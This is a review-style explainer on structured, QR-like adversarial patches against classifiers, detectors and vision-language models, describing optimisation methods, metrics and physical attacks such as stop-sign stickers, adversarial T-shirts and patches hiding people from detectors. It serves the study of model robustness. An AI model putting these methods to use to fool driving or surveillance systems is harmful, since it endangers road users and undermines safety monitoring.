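# QR-like and other structured adversarial patterns against vision models

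## How vision models read an image and what a patch attack does

An adversarial patch is a visible, localized region of an image that an attacker has designed to make a computer vision model err. The model might be a classifier, which gives an image one label from a list; an object detector, which draws boxes around the things in an image; or a vision-language model, which describes an image or answers questions about it. Many published patches look like irregular smears of colour because their makers let every pixel take whatever value worked best. Fewer are grids of black and white cells, some of which copy the corner squares of a QR code.

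Any effect these QR-like patches have comes from the model's calculations on the image. Unlike the fraudulent QR codes that lead phones to dangerous websites, they need not carry a message, and nobody has to scan them.

### From pixels to a label

A vision model receives an image as a table of numbers. Each pixel in a colour image has three numbers, for the brightness of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A colour image 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, therefore contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

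A convolutional network processes an image's pixel values with filters, which are small squares of weights, often 3 by 3. The network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath, records the sum of the products, and repeats this across the image. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive ones on its right gives a large sum at a vertical edge with dark pixels on the left and light ones on the right. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's output, so numbers deeper in the network depend on larger areas of the image. The network then combines these numbers from across the image into one score per class, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. VGG16 and ResNet-50, two frequent targets of attacks, work this way.

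Convolutions turned out to be dispensable. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, classified images with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Their Vision Transformer cuts the image into equal squares and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. With squares of 16 pixels, a 224-pixel image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. (Researchers often call these squares "patches" as well, an unlucky coincidence.)

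The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention. In each layer, the network compares every token with every other token, computes a weight for each pair, and replaces each token with a weighted average of information from all of them. A square in the corner can therefore alter the representation of a square in the centre in a single layer, whereas a stack of small filters needs many layers to carry a signal that far. If the model cuts a 224-pixel image into 14-pixel squares, a patch 37 pixels wide covers under 3% of the area and touches between 9 and 16 of the 256 tokens, but all the other tokens draw information from the ones it touches.

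Object detectors use the same two kinds of machinery, but they propose many regions and give each one a box, a class and a confidence score. An attacker therefore has to disturb several boxes at once. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* that this is why patches made for classifiers usually fail against detectors.

### CLIP and the models that reuse it

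*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that takes its labels as text instead of having a fixed list of them, as an ordinary classifier does. An image encoder (a convolutional ResNet or a Vision Transformer) and a text encoder each turn their input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The two embeddings have the same length, so software can compare a picture directly with a phrase. Radford and colleagues trained both encoders on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the training raised the similarity of the N true pairings and lowered that of the N² − N false ones.

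The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a sentence for each candidate label. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes the procedure as putting each label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}", embedding each sentence, and choosing the label whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples for the specific task. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million examples on which that network was trained.

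A toy example with two numbers per embedding shows how a patch can change a model's answer. Suppose the image embedding is (3, 4), and the embeddings of the sentences for "cat" and "dog" are (4, 3) and (0, 5). The image's cosine similarities to the two sentences are 0.96 and 0.80, so the model answers "cat". If a patch shifts the image embedding to (1, 5) while the sentence embeddings stay the same, the similarities become 0.75 and 0.98, and the model answers "dog". The attacker only has to make "dog" score higher than "cat", which doesn't require erasing the cat.

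Captioning and visual question answering models often start from such an encoder and pass its output through a connecting module into a language model, which writes the text. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo build on OpenAI's CLIP encoder, and InstructBLIP builds on a relative called EVA-CLIP. A weakness in one encoder can therefore affect many products built on it. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), such a weakness reaches all the downstream models and the robots that run on them. The survey's example is AnyAttack, a method whose image perturbations worked against CLIP, BLIP, BLIP-2 and commercial systems. But the language model commonly receives many tokens from the encoder, while CLIP classifies from a single summary embedding, so a pattern that changes CLIP's label may leave much of a caption intact.

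### The patch equation

The earliest attacks on deep networks added a faint perturbation to every pixel and kept each change too small for a person to notice. A patch attack reverses both choices. It touches only a small region, and within that region it may change the colours as much as it likes. In symbols:

adversarial image = (1 − mask) × image + mask × pattern

The mask is a table with the same height and width as the image, containing a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 everywhere else. The formula multiplies pixel by pixel, so it keeps the original pixel where the mask is 0 and replaces it with the pattern's value where the mask is 1. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.30 and the pattern's value there is 0.95, the result is 0.95 if the mask is 1 and 0.30 if it is 0.

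Attackers use gradients to choose the values in the pattern, because a colour patch of 37 by 37 pixels has 4,107 of them, far too many to find by guessing. They first define a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from making the mistake they want. The gradient of the loss shows whether slightly increasing each value in the pattern would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Software computes the whole gradient at once by working backwards through the network. Developers use the same calculation to adjust a model's weights during training, but an attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the pattern instead.

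The software then repeats a loop, often for hundreds of rounds. In each round, it pastes the current pattern into the image, runs the model, computes the loss and its gradient, and changes every value in the pattern slightly in the direction that helps the attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the two best-known methods in its guide to attacks on machine learning. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes one such step, while Projected Gradient Descent takes many and brings the values back into the permitted range after each one. DPatch, an early patch attack against detectors, skipped this correction and produced brightness values that no real image can contain, according to Sharma and colleagues.

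### One sticker for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) gave these attacks their name in *Adversarial Patch*. They wanted a sticker that would work in scenes they had never photographed, so they optimised a single pattern over many images, placing it at a random position, size and rotation in every round. They maximised the average log probability that the classifier gave to a target class across all these variations. A pattern that scores well on that average cannot rely on a particular background or position.

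"Adversarial Patch" demonstrated the attack on a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook, which VGG16 labelled "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, was far less effective than the optimised patch. A patch trained on four networks also worked on a fifth, but it had to be much larger than one made for a single known image and model. The sticker had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the view.

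The patch's effect is well established, but its cause is less so. Brown and colleagues believed that a classifier, which must give one label to a picture with several objects, learns in training to pick out the most salient one, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. They did not test this separately. Sharma and colleagues consider it refuted by later work on LaVAN, a smaller patch that fools classifiers when placed away from the main object.

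### What the attacker can do

"The patch fooled the model" can describe achievements of very different difficulty. Five choices account for most of the variation.

| Choice | Usually easier | Usually harder |
|---|---|---|
| Access to gradients | White-box: the attacker has the model's weights and computes gradients directly | Black-box: the attacker submits street scenes to a driving model and sees only its answers |
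| Reuse | Per-image: a fresh pattern for each photograph | Universal: one pattern for every photograph |
| Goal | Untargeted: the banana becomes anything except "banana" | Targeted: the banana becomes "toaster" |
| Medium | Digital: the attacker overwrites pixels in the image file | Physical: a camera photographs a printed sticker |
| Route | Direct: the attacker optimises on the model under attack | Transferred: the attacker optimises on CLIP and then tries the image on a captioning model |

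A transferred attack uses gradients from one model, called the surrogate, to attack another. "White-box" and "black-box" describe the attacker's relation to a particular model, so one image can be both. InfraQR, a QR-like attack on infrared images, is white-box against the CLIP-style encoders that supply its gradients and black-box against the captioning models that are later given the same images.

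"Black-box" is also a loose term. NIST applies it to attackers who know little or nothing about how the model works internally but may be able to query it. Some receive confidence scores, from which they can estimate gradients, and others receive only the final label. Recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who relies on transfer alone may send none. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a realistic case. The attacker can submit images to driving models and read their scene descriptions, but does not know which model a given car runs and may put patches only where advertisements already hang, on billboards and bus shelters.

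An attacker who uses a printed pattern does not need access to the image file, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out. But ink, lighting, distance and the camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the model.

### Counting success

Studies measure success in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable. The simplest measure is accuracy drop, the percentage of images the model labels correctly before the attack minus the percentage afterwards, expressed in percentage points. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of eligible images on which the attack meets its stated goal, but researchers differ on which images are eligible. *InfraQR* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, which is sensible because it excludes errors the attack did not cause.

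Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly. With the patch in place, it still labels 32 of those 80 correctly, and it also happens to get 4 of the other 20 right. Accuracy is now 36%, a drop of 44 points. The ASR on the images that started out correct is 48 out of 80, or 60%. Counting every wrong answer among all 100 images would give 64%. If the goal was to produce the label "toaster", and only 12 images received it, the targeted success rate over all 100 images is 12%. All four figures describe the same run, and they are close only when the model starts near 100% accuracy and the goal is untargeted.

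Detectors need another measure because a picture may contain many objects, and a detector can miss some or report ones that aren't there. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A box counts as a match if it overlaps the true box by enough, often at least half of the area the two cover together. Average precision (AP) summarises, on a scale from 0 to 1, how precise the detector remains as less confident boxes are included and recall rises.

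In a simple version of the calculation, a street has four pedestrians and a detector draws four boxes, which from most to least confident are right, right, wrong and right. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4. The missed pedestrian contributes 0, so AP is 2.75 / 4, or about 0.69. If a patch then hides the pedestrian in the second box, precision at the two remaining correct boxes is 1 and 2/3, and AP falls to about 0.42. False detections also lower AP, so a fall in AP alone is not enough to tell whether the detector missed the person wearing the patch.

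### A real QR code

The Japanese company Denso Wave devised the QR code in 1994 to track car parts. Its squares, called modules, stand for 1 when dark and 0 when light. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *QR code bar code symbology specification* (2024), defines sizes from version 1, with 21 by 21 modules, to version 40, with 177 by 177.

Three corners of a QR code each hold a finder pattern, a 7 by 7 square made of a dark border, a light ring and a dark 3 by 3 centre. A line through the middle of the pattern crosses dark and light in the proportions 1:1:3:1:1, a sequence the inventors chose because it is rare in other printed matter. The three squares let a scanner find the code's position, size and tilt. In a version 1 code they take up 147 of the 441 modules, or a third. Another 208 hold the message and its error correction, and the rest mainly help the scanner read the grid.

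Error correction lets the scanner rebuild damaged parts of the message from redundant data. The standard offers four levels, which recover roughly 7%, 15%, 25% or 30% of the data units. The finder patterns have no such protection, and a code that loses one will usually not scan.

A QR scanner classifies each module as dark or light and discards the exact shade, so a slightly grey module reads the same as a black one. A vision model has no such step, and its filters or tokens take in the brightness values as they are, so a module at 0.9 is a different input from a module at 1.

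## What counts as a structured pattern, and what it is compared with

Researchers call QR-like grids, webs of curved lines and textures borrowed from computer graphics "structured". The word covers four properties, and a pattern can have any of them without the others: it may have few free values, those values may come from a restricted set, parts of it may be fixed in advance, and its maker may not have tried to make it look like a natural object.

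### Four properties

A free value is a number that the attacker's software can change. InfraQR has 294 of them, one for each cell outside its fixed corner squares. Its patch is usually 37 pixels wide, so a greyscale patch of that size with every pixel free would have 1,369. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses only 85 for its infrared patch, which starts as a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Each of the 25 cells has a number that decides whether its outline appears, and each of the 60 edges has a number that bends it into a curve. Hu, Dong and colleagues chose this design because a search through thousands of separate pixels can settle on isolated specks that work in the image file but not after the patch is manufactured and viewed through an infrared camera.

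Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, needed only four numbers. Procedural noise is a family of formulas that graphics artists use to generate textures. One of them, Perlin noise, gives each corner of an invisible grid a random direction and blends smoothly between the corners. The attack adds up copies of this at finer and finer scales, calls the sum S, and passes it through a sine wave:

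texture(x, y) = sin(2π × f × S(x, y))

If S rises from 0 to 1 across part of the image and f is 4, the sine completes four cycles there, so the texture shows four light bands and four dark ones. The attacker sets the number of copies, the width and height of the grid squares, and f. Those four numbers and the random directions determine every pixel.

The number of free values in a pattern doesn't determine its number of brightness levels. The Perlin texture has few free values but passes through every shade between its extremes, while the curved grid draws all its lines in a single colour, black by default. A patch of InfraQR's size in which every pixel had to be black or white would have only two levels but more than a thousand free values. InfraQR's cells may take any grey, but a penalty pushes them towards black or white, so the pattern is nearly binary.

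The fixed parts are those the software never changes. In InfraQR, they are the three finder-style anchors. *QR-Structured Thermal Triggers for Targeted Semantic Attacks on Infrared Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fixes more of the QR layout, including the areas that correspond to the timing marks, format information and blank margin. Each remaining module can be cold, neutral or hot, so it darkens the infrared image, leaves it unchanged or brightens it.

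The last property separates grids from naturalistic patches. Early printed patches that hid people from detectors were easy for human observers to notice, as *DisPatch* (2025) recounts, so later attackers used image generators to make patches that show animals and other common things. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method that generates a patch with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to produce realistic pictures, and optimises the network's input numbers instead of the pixels. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) applies the same idea to a diffusion model. It adds a perturbation to the compressed code of an image, penalises large departures from the original code, and decodes the result into a patch. That code can be much shorter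 than the list of pixels, so a naturalistic patch may also have comparatively few free values. But nearly all of the generator's outputs look like plausible pictures, unlike any 21 by 21 grid.

The free-pixel patch is at the other end. *InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) optimises a greyscale square, typically 50 pixels wide, against infrared vision-language models. Each of its 2,500 pixels can take any shade of grey, and the optimisation only weakly penalises sharp differences between neighbours.

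| Pattern | Free values | Permitted values | Fixed parts | Natural look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraQR | 294 | Greys, pushed towards black or white | Three corner squares | No |
| Curved grid | 85 | One line colour | Cell corners and line width | No |
| Perlin texture | 4, plus random directions | Continuous range | None | No |
| InfraPatch | 2,500 | Any grey | None | No |
| GAN patch | The generator's input numbers | Whatever the generator can draw | None in the picture | Yes |

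A structured, non-natural pattern in the strict sense has far fewer free values than pixels and does not imitate a natural object. This definition includes the first three rows and excludes the last two. Such patterns often also have restricted values or fixed parts, and QR-like patterns usually have both.

### Three things called noise

The claim that structured patterns are "more disruptive than noise" has at least three meanings, because researchers use "noise" for three different things. The first is random noise, whose values are drawn by chance without using a model. The second is a faint perturbation of a whole image and the third is a free-pixel patch, both of which attackers optimise against a model. Sharma and colleagues use "noise" for both the faint perturbation and the contents of a patch, and the name LaVAN stands for "localised and visible adversarial noise". Procedural noise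 is also confusingly named, because it is one of the most tightly structured patterns in the literature.

Random noise is the easiest of the three to beat. In the InfraPatch experiments, Hu and colleagues tried to make models report a giraffe in 300 synthetic infrared images that contained none. Their optimised patch, covering about 5% of the image, succeeded on 95.15% of eligible images with a CLIP classifier, 86% with the captioning model BLIP-2 and 100% with LLaVA-1.5, which had to answer a yes-or-no question. A patch of random greys of the same area succeeded on 0% with all three. (The random patch may still have changed some answers. It just never produced a giraffe.)

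Optimisation can explain that gap but structure cannot, because InfraPatch has no grid or anchors. A study showing only that an optimised QR-like grid beats random noise therefore confirms that optimisation works, which was not in doubt. To test structure, a study has to hold optimisation constant by comparing random grids with random pixels, or optimised grids with optimised pixels.

Co and colleagues made the first kind of comparison, testing textures with randomly chosen settings against random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by the full permitted amount. The textures fooled the networks far more often. This is good evidence that structure can matter without optimisation, although the study tested faint textures over whole images, not black and white patches.

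A patch is also hard to compare with a faint perturbation, because a patch changes a few pixels a lot and a faint perturbation changes many pixels slightly. Take a greyscale image 224 pixels on a side, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes all 50,176 pixels by 8/255, or about 0.03, makes a total change of about 1,574. A patch 37 pixels on a side that changes each of its 1,369 pixels by 0.5 makes a total change of about 685. But if the changes are squared before adding, as in many measures of distance, the total is about 49 for the perturbation and 342 for the patch. Either one can count as the larger change, so a claim that one is "more disruptive for the same amount of change" is meaningful only if it comes with a measure of change.

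A free-pixel patch is a demanding baseline for a grid pattern because it can reproduce any grid of the same size. The best possible grid therefore cannot beat the best possible free-pixel patch on the images and model used to build them. A grid can do better only if the software finds good patterns more easily among the smaller set of possible grids, or if those patterns work better on other images, on other models or in front of a camera.

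Some patterns fall between these categories. The thermal trigger that Chen and colleagues designed is a QR-like grid, as structured as InfraQR and confined to one region of the image like a patch. The attack adds a low-contrast version of the grid to the scene, as with a faint perturbation, rather than replacing the pixels. It also blurs and rounds the grid's modules and penalises visible distortion.

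### A QR code that scans and fools a classifier

InfraQR resembles a QR code, but its makers never meant it to scan. In *Surreptitious Adversarial Examples through Functioning QR Code*, Chindaudom, Siritanawan and colleagues (2022) wanted a patch that would both scan and fool a vision model. They reasoned that people would be less suspicious of a patch with an obvious everyday purpose.

Their method starts with a real QR code for some chosen text or link. The software keeps the code's dark modules black and optimises the rest of the patch's pixels. The objective is close to the one Brown and colleagues used for their toaster sticker. It maximises the average log probability of the target class over many images and random positions, here with rotations of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The classifier was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The software moves on to the next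 image when the network's confidence in the target class reaches 90% or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

This patch is a hard case for the definition because many of its parts are fixed, but its light areas are free pixels in full colour. If half of a 74 by 74 pixel code is dark, about 2,700 pixels remain free, each with three colour values, for a total of about 8,200 free values. By that count, the working QR code is much less structured than InfraQR and is most accurately described as a free-pixel patch with a QR code overlaid on it.

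The two purposes conflict because optimisation sometimes turns light areas black, which leaves the code unreadable to a scanner. To fix this, Chindaudom and colleagues added a constant, τ, to every fully black pixel that did not belong to the code. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a τ of 48 turns black into dark grey. Raising τ makes the code easier to read but overwrites values that optimisation had set to fool the classifier.

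To measure attack strength, they pasted patches for the class "panpipe" into 3,492 ImageNet images, always in the same place, and recorded the classifier's average confidence in "panpipe" as τ rose from 0 to 89. To test scannability, they displayed the patches on a computer screen and tried to read them with a Samsung Galaxy S10 phone.

| | Square patch | Circular patch |
|---|---|---|
| Size in a 299-pixel image | 74 × 74 pixels | 100 pixels across |
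| Share of the image | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Lowest τ at which the phone read the code | about 48 | about 42 |
| Confidence in "panpipe" near zero | by τ = 80 | by τ = 80 |

At settings from roughly the forties to the seventies, the code scans and the attack still partly works. The circular patch kept a higher average confidence than the square one until both were close to zero. Chindaudom and colleagues attribute this to the square's corners and edges, which they think compete with the rest of the pattern for the network's attention. But the circle also covers about 43% more area, and larger patches are generally stronger, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of shape.

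It is also not a demonstration in the physical world, because the phone photographed a screen while the classifier received patches pasted into image files. No single camera image was tested on both the scanner and the classifier. As the paper acknowledges, scanning also depends on the app, distance, reflections and room lighting, so 42 and 48 are thresholds for one phone in one setting.

A larger test used five square patches, aimed at the classes orangutan, airliner, airship, high bar and iPod, on 70,000 images. Any wrong label counted as a success. Success rates were highest for pictures of valleys (95%) and forelands (94%) and lowest for monarch butterflies (5.25%) and odometers (4.86%). Chindaudom and colleagues conclude that large repeating patterns are easier to overwhelm than distinctive, non-repeating details. The results for valleys and odometers fit this conclusion, but Dalmatians,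 which have repeating spots, were among the most resistant classes at 5.97%. These patches had not gone through the brightness adjustment, so the high rates were not measured on patches known to scan.

The airship patch also worked on two networks that weren't used to train it. It changed the label of 80% of valley pictures on ResNet-50 and 96.3% on VGG16, compared with 85.9% on Inception v3, the network it was trained on. Some classes that resisted the patch on Inception v3 were more vulnerable on the new networks. For Dalmatians, the rate was 12.3% on Inception v3 but 65.3% on ResNet-50. Part of that gap could be due to differences in how well the networks recognise these pictures without a patch.

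Sharma and colleagues cite QR patches as an example of a general trade-off, in which tighter constraints make a patch less conspicuous but also less effective. The brightness results fit that view. The training curves fit it less well, because over the first 1,000 updates, training loss improved about as fast for a square patch with a QR code as for one without. Training loss doesn't measure success on new images, however. Chindaudom and colleagues did not include an ordinary, unoptimised QR code as a control, so their experiments don't show how much disruption any QR code would cause just by being there.

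### When the harm is in the message

QR-code phishing, or "quishing", differs from an adversarial attack on an image classifier. The code contains a link to a fraudulent website, and the harm comes from that link, with the person who scans it as the victim. An attacker could encode the same link with a different level of error correction, which would rearrange many of the modules, and the new code would be just as dangerous. The effect of an adversarial pattern depends instead on the arrangement and exact shades of its cells.

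The obvious defence against quishing is to decode the link and check it before opening it, but this doesn't work against a pattern that contains no link. Some researchers inspect the code's modules, but they use them as clues to the message. *Detecting Quishing Attacks with Machine Learning Techniques Through QR Code Analysis* (2025) trains classifiers to separate phishing codes from harmless ones by their pixels, so that nobody has to open the link. *QRïS* (2025) uses 24 features of the code's structure for the same purpose.

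Such clues can be misleading. *ALFA* (2026) tests a detector of this type on 100 decorated codes, 50 phishing and 50 legitimate. Before a step to repair misread modules was added, the detector caught 44 of the phishing codes but also flagged 34 of the legitimate ones.

If the patch that Chindaudom and colleagues designed contained a phishing link, its pixels could fool a classifier and its link could take a phone user to a malicious website. The two attacks would need separate defenses, such as retraining the classifier and blocking the website.

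### QR codes compared with patches that help

*Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reverses the usual aim of a patch attack. It optimises a patch for each class to lower the model's loss on the correct label instead of raising it, so that a classifier recognises objects of that class more reliably. Because the patches are optimised, the results are not evidence about how ordinary QR codes affect classifiers, though they are easy to misread that way. A patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points on ImageNet pictures degraded by blur, snow and similar corruptions. In a test with printed patches, a standard classifier recognised a toy racing car in 22% of 18 poses without its patch and in 83% with it.

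As one baseline, Salman and colleagues made a QR code for each ImageNet class, pasted it into the pictures of that class, and corrupted the pictures. They then tried to read the codes with Pyzbar, an ordinary barcode-reading program, without using the image classifier. This performed much worse than the optimised patches. The result shows that a barcode reader often fails on corrupted codes, but it doesn't show whether a QR code helps a network processing the same picture, distracts it, or has no effect.

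In another of their baselines, they gave each class a fixed patch of random values and trained a new classifier on pictures containing these patches. They did not optimise the patches against a model, but the classifier learned to use them as labels, so this random noise carried information about the class. This classifier still did worse on corrupted pictures than an unmodified one did with optimised patches.

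## Printed and manufactured patterns

A vision model receives exact colour values, so any change between the image file and the photograph can weaken an adversarial pattern. Attackers therefore simulate these changes during optimisation, and each simulation method favours some kinds of structure over others.

### From file to camera

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and they often get the rest slightly wrong. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found large colour errors even in good commercial 3D prints, and the errors varied from one print to the next (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2017). Sun, shade and the camera then change the brightness and contrast. Many attackers add a non-printability score, which penalises colours far from those a printer can produce, but it doesn't account for lighting.

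Distance is a particular problem for patterns made of cells. Suppose a person 170 cm tall is 170 pixels tall in a picture and holds a patch 40 cm wide, divided into 20 by 20 cells. The patch is 40 pixels wide, so each cell gets 2 by 2 pixels. At twice the distance each cell gets one pixel, and at four times the distance each pixel covers four cells. If two of those cells are black and two are white, the camera records mid-grey and the pattern there is lost. Blur from the lens or from movement also mixes neighbouring cells. A slanted view squeezes the pattern in one direction, and folds in cloth bend some rows and hide others.

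The first physical experiments avoided most of the distortions that an attack outside the laboratory would have to survive. Athalye and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Kurakin and colleagues, who printed perturbed images with QR codes beside them. Software used the codes, which were not part of the attack, to straighten and crop each photograph before a classifier labelled it.

### Optimising over random transformations

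The standard countermeasure is expectation over transformation, the method behind the toaster sticker that Brown and colleagues made. Athalye and colleagues introduced it in a general form, in which the software maximises a pattern's average success over any chosen range of distortions:

maximise the average, over random transformations t, of log P(target class | t(image with pattern))

In each round the software draws new transformations and computes the gradient through them back to the pattern's values. (The original version also penalises visible changes to the object, which patch attacks usually leave out.)

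Averaging over sharp and blurred images can change which pattern is best. Suppose a finely detailed pattern succeeds on 95% of sharp images and 5% of blurred ones, and a coarse pattern succeeds on 70% and 60%. An attacker who tests only sharp images picks the fine pattern. If half the images are blurred, the fine pattern succeeds on 50% of all images and the coarse one on 65%.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class. They allowed rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaling between 0.9 and 1.4, shifts, small brightness changes and random noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label under 96.4% of the transformations. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times while walking around it. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso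 in 59.

The method generally needs a larger perturbation to cover a wider range of transformations, and it gives no guarantee outside the range the attacker chose. If the simulation doesn't include blur, for example, nothing steers the software away from fine detail.

Expectation over transformation should favour coarse elements, strong contrast and repetition, although it does not require any of them. Contrast helps because the camera adds noise. Noise of about 0.1 can hide the difference between greys at 0.45 and 0.55, whereas black and white are 1.0 apart. A grid of large black and white cells fits this description, but an optimised smear of bold colour can have the same advantages.

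### Penalising differences between neighbours

Attackers often add a second term to the loss, the total variation of the pattern. For each pixel, it combines the difference from the next pixel across with the difference from the next pixel down:

total variation = sum over all pixels of √((difference across)² + (difference down)²)

Multiplying this sum by a weight and adding it to the loss makes the software favour patterns with less change between neighbours. Isolated specks add a lot to the loss, and they are also the details a camera is most likely to miss. Hu, Dong and colleagues were also concerned about specks when they chose a curved grid for their infrared patch.

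Total variation penalizes frequent edges, but it penalizes a sharp edge no more than a gradual change between the same two values, so the common description of it as a preference for smoothness is only partly right. A row of ten pixels that alternate between black and white has a total variation of 9. The total is 1 if five black pixels come before five white ones, and also 1 if the row changes gradually from black to white. The penalty is therefore compatible with black and white blocks as long as the blocks are large. In a patch of fixed size, doubling the width of the cells roughly halves the length of the borders between them, which lowers the penalty by about the same proportion.

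*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) measured how the weight of this penalty affects an attack on a car detector. The patch was a set of free-pixel strips around a car seen from above. Woo and Lee scored it by the average percentage reduction in the detector's objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object.

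| Weight of total variation | Reduction in objectness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.18% |
| 1 | 80.79% |
| 2.5 | 79.37% |
| 4 | 76.23% |
| 5.5 | 72.54% |
| 20 | 53.52% |
| 40 | 47.19% |

The attack was weakest with no penalty. Like a grid, the penalty may have made good patterns easier to find, or it may have favoured patterns that work better on new images. The experiment does not separate these two effects. The tests were digital, so the gain did not come from more faithful printing.

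At a weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour, yet they still reduced objectness by 47%, compared with 21% for strips of random noise. Random noise is therefore a weak baseline, since a nearly plain strip in a well-chosen colour can have a larger effect.

### Bending a pattern like cloth

A patch that works on cardboard may fail on a shirt because clothing can bend straight lines, while rotation, scaling and changes of viewpoint keep them straight. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) added this bending to the simulation with thin-plate splines, a method of smoothly warping an image so that selected points move to new places.

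The selected points are called control points. To find realistic movements for them, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed a person moving in it, and located the corners of the squares in each frame. Matching the corners between two frames shows how the cloth moved at those points. The spline fills in the movement everywhere else:

movement at (x, y) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + sum over control points i of cᵢ × U(distance to point i)

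where U(r) = r² log r. One copy of the formula gives the horizontal movement and another the vertical. The three a terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the c terms bend it. Software solves for all of these numbers from the matched corners, then applies the resulting warps to the pattern during optimisation.

The resulting shirt succeeded against YOLOv2, a widely used detector, 74% of the time in image files and 57% of the time when someone wore it in front of a camera. An earlier patch designed for cardboard succeeded only 18% of the time when printed on a shirt.

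Warping should weaken patterns that depend on long straight rows, or on three corner squares at exact distances, more than patterns whose parts work on their own, because a fold can hide half of the shirt and bend the rest. Xu and colleagues' results don't test this prediction on grids, because they optimised free pixels with a total-variation penalty and used the checkerboard only for measurement.

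### Black and white stickers on a stop sign

Some of the earliest well-known physical attacks used plain black and white shapes. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) wanted to make a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, using alterations that people would take for graffiti.

The researchers chose the stickers' positions in two stages. They first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, which concentrated the changes where the classifier was most sensitive. They then placed a graffiti-like mask over those areas and optimised again inside it. Their training images included both synthetic distortions and real photographs of signs at various distances and angles, because they suspected that simulation alone would miss some physical effects.

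The main target was a small convolutional network that recognised 17 American road signs with 91% accuracy. Eykholt and colleagues photographed the altered stop sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from about 1.5 to 12 metres away. Stickers arranged as abstract blocks made the network classify the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 cases, and stickers forming the words "love" and "hate" did so in 10. Some of the successes were narrow. With the abstract stickers, at 1.5 metres and an angle of 45 degrees, the network's confidence was 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop".

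In a second test they drove towards the sign at up to about 32 km/h while filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames. A version made for a second network, which was trained mostly on German signs, succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

These results are strong, but they apply to a classifier that receives neatly cropped signs, because the researchers cropped every image by hand. When they cropped more randomly, the targeted success rate fell to 70% on the American network and 60% on the German one. A car also has to find a sign before it can classify it, and detectors of the time were harder to fool. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the reply by Lu and colleagues, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues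 soon adapted their method to attack a YOLO detector.

The stickers are structured in that they have few colours and fixed outlines, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether structure helps. Its baseline was a clean sign, which the networks classified correctly, and it did not test arbitrary black and white stickers in the same places.

### A printed patch that hides people

Unlike stop signs, people vary in shape, clothing and pose. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of their body, meant to hide them from YOLOv2. Their loss combined the highest objectness score in the image, the total variation and the non-printability score. During optimisation they rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise.

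They ran the detector on unaltered photographs of pedestrians and counted its detections as the correct answers, so recall without a patch was 100% by definition. They then pasted patches into the test photographs.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Optimised to lower the "person" class score | 77.58% |
| Optimised to lower class score × objectness | 39.31% |
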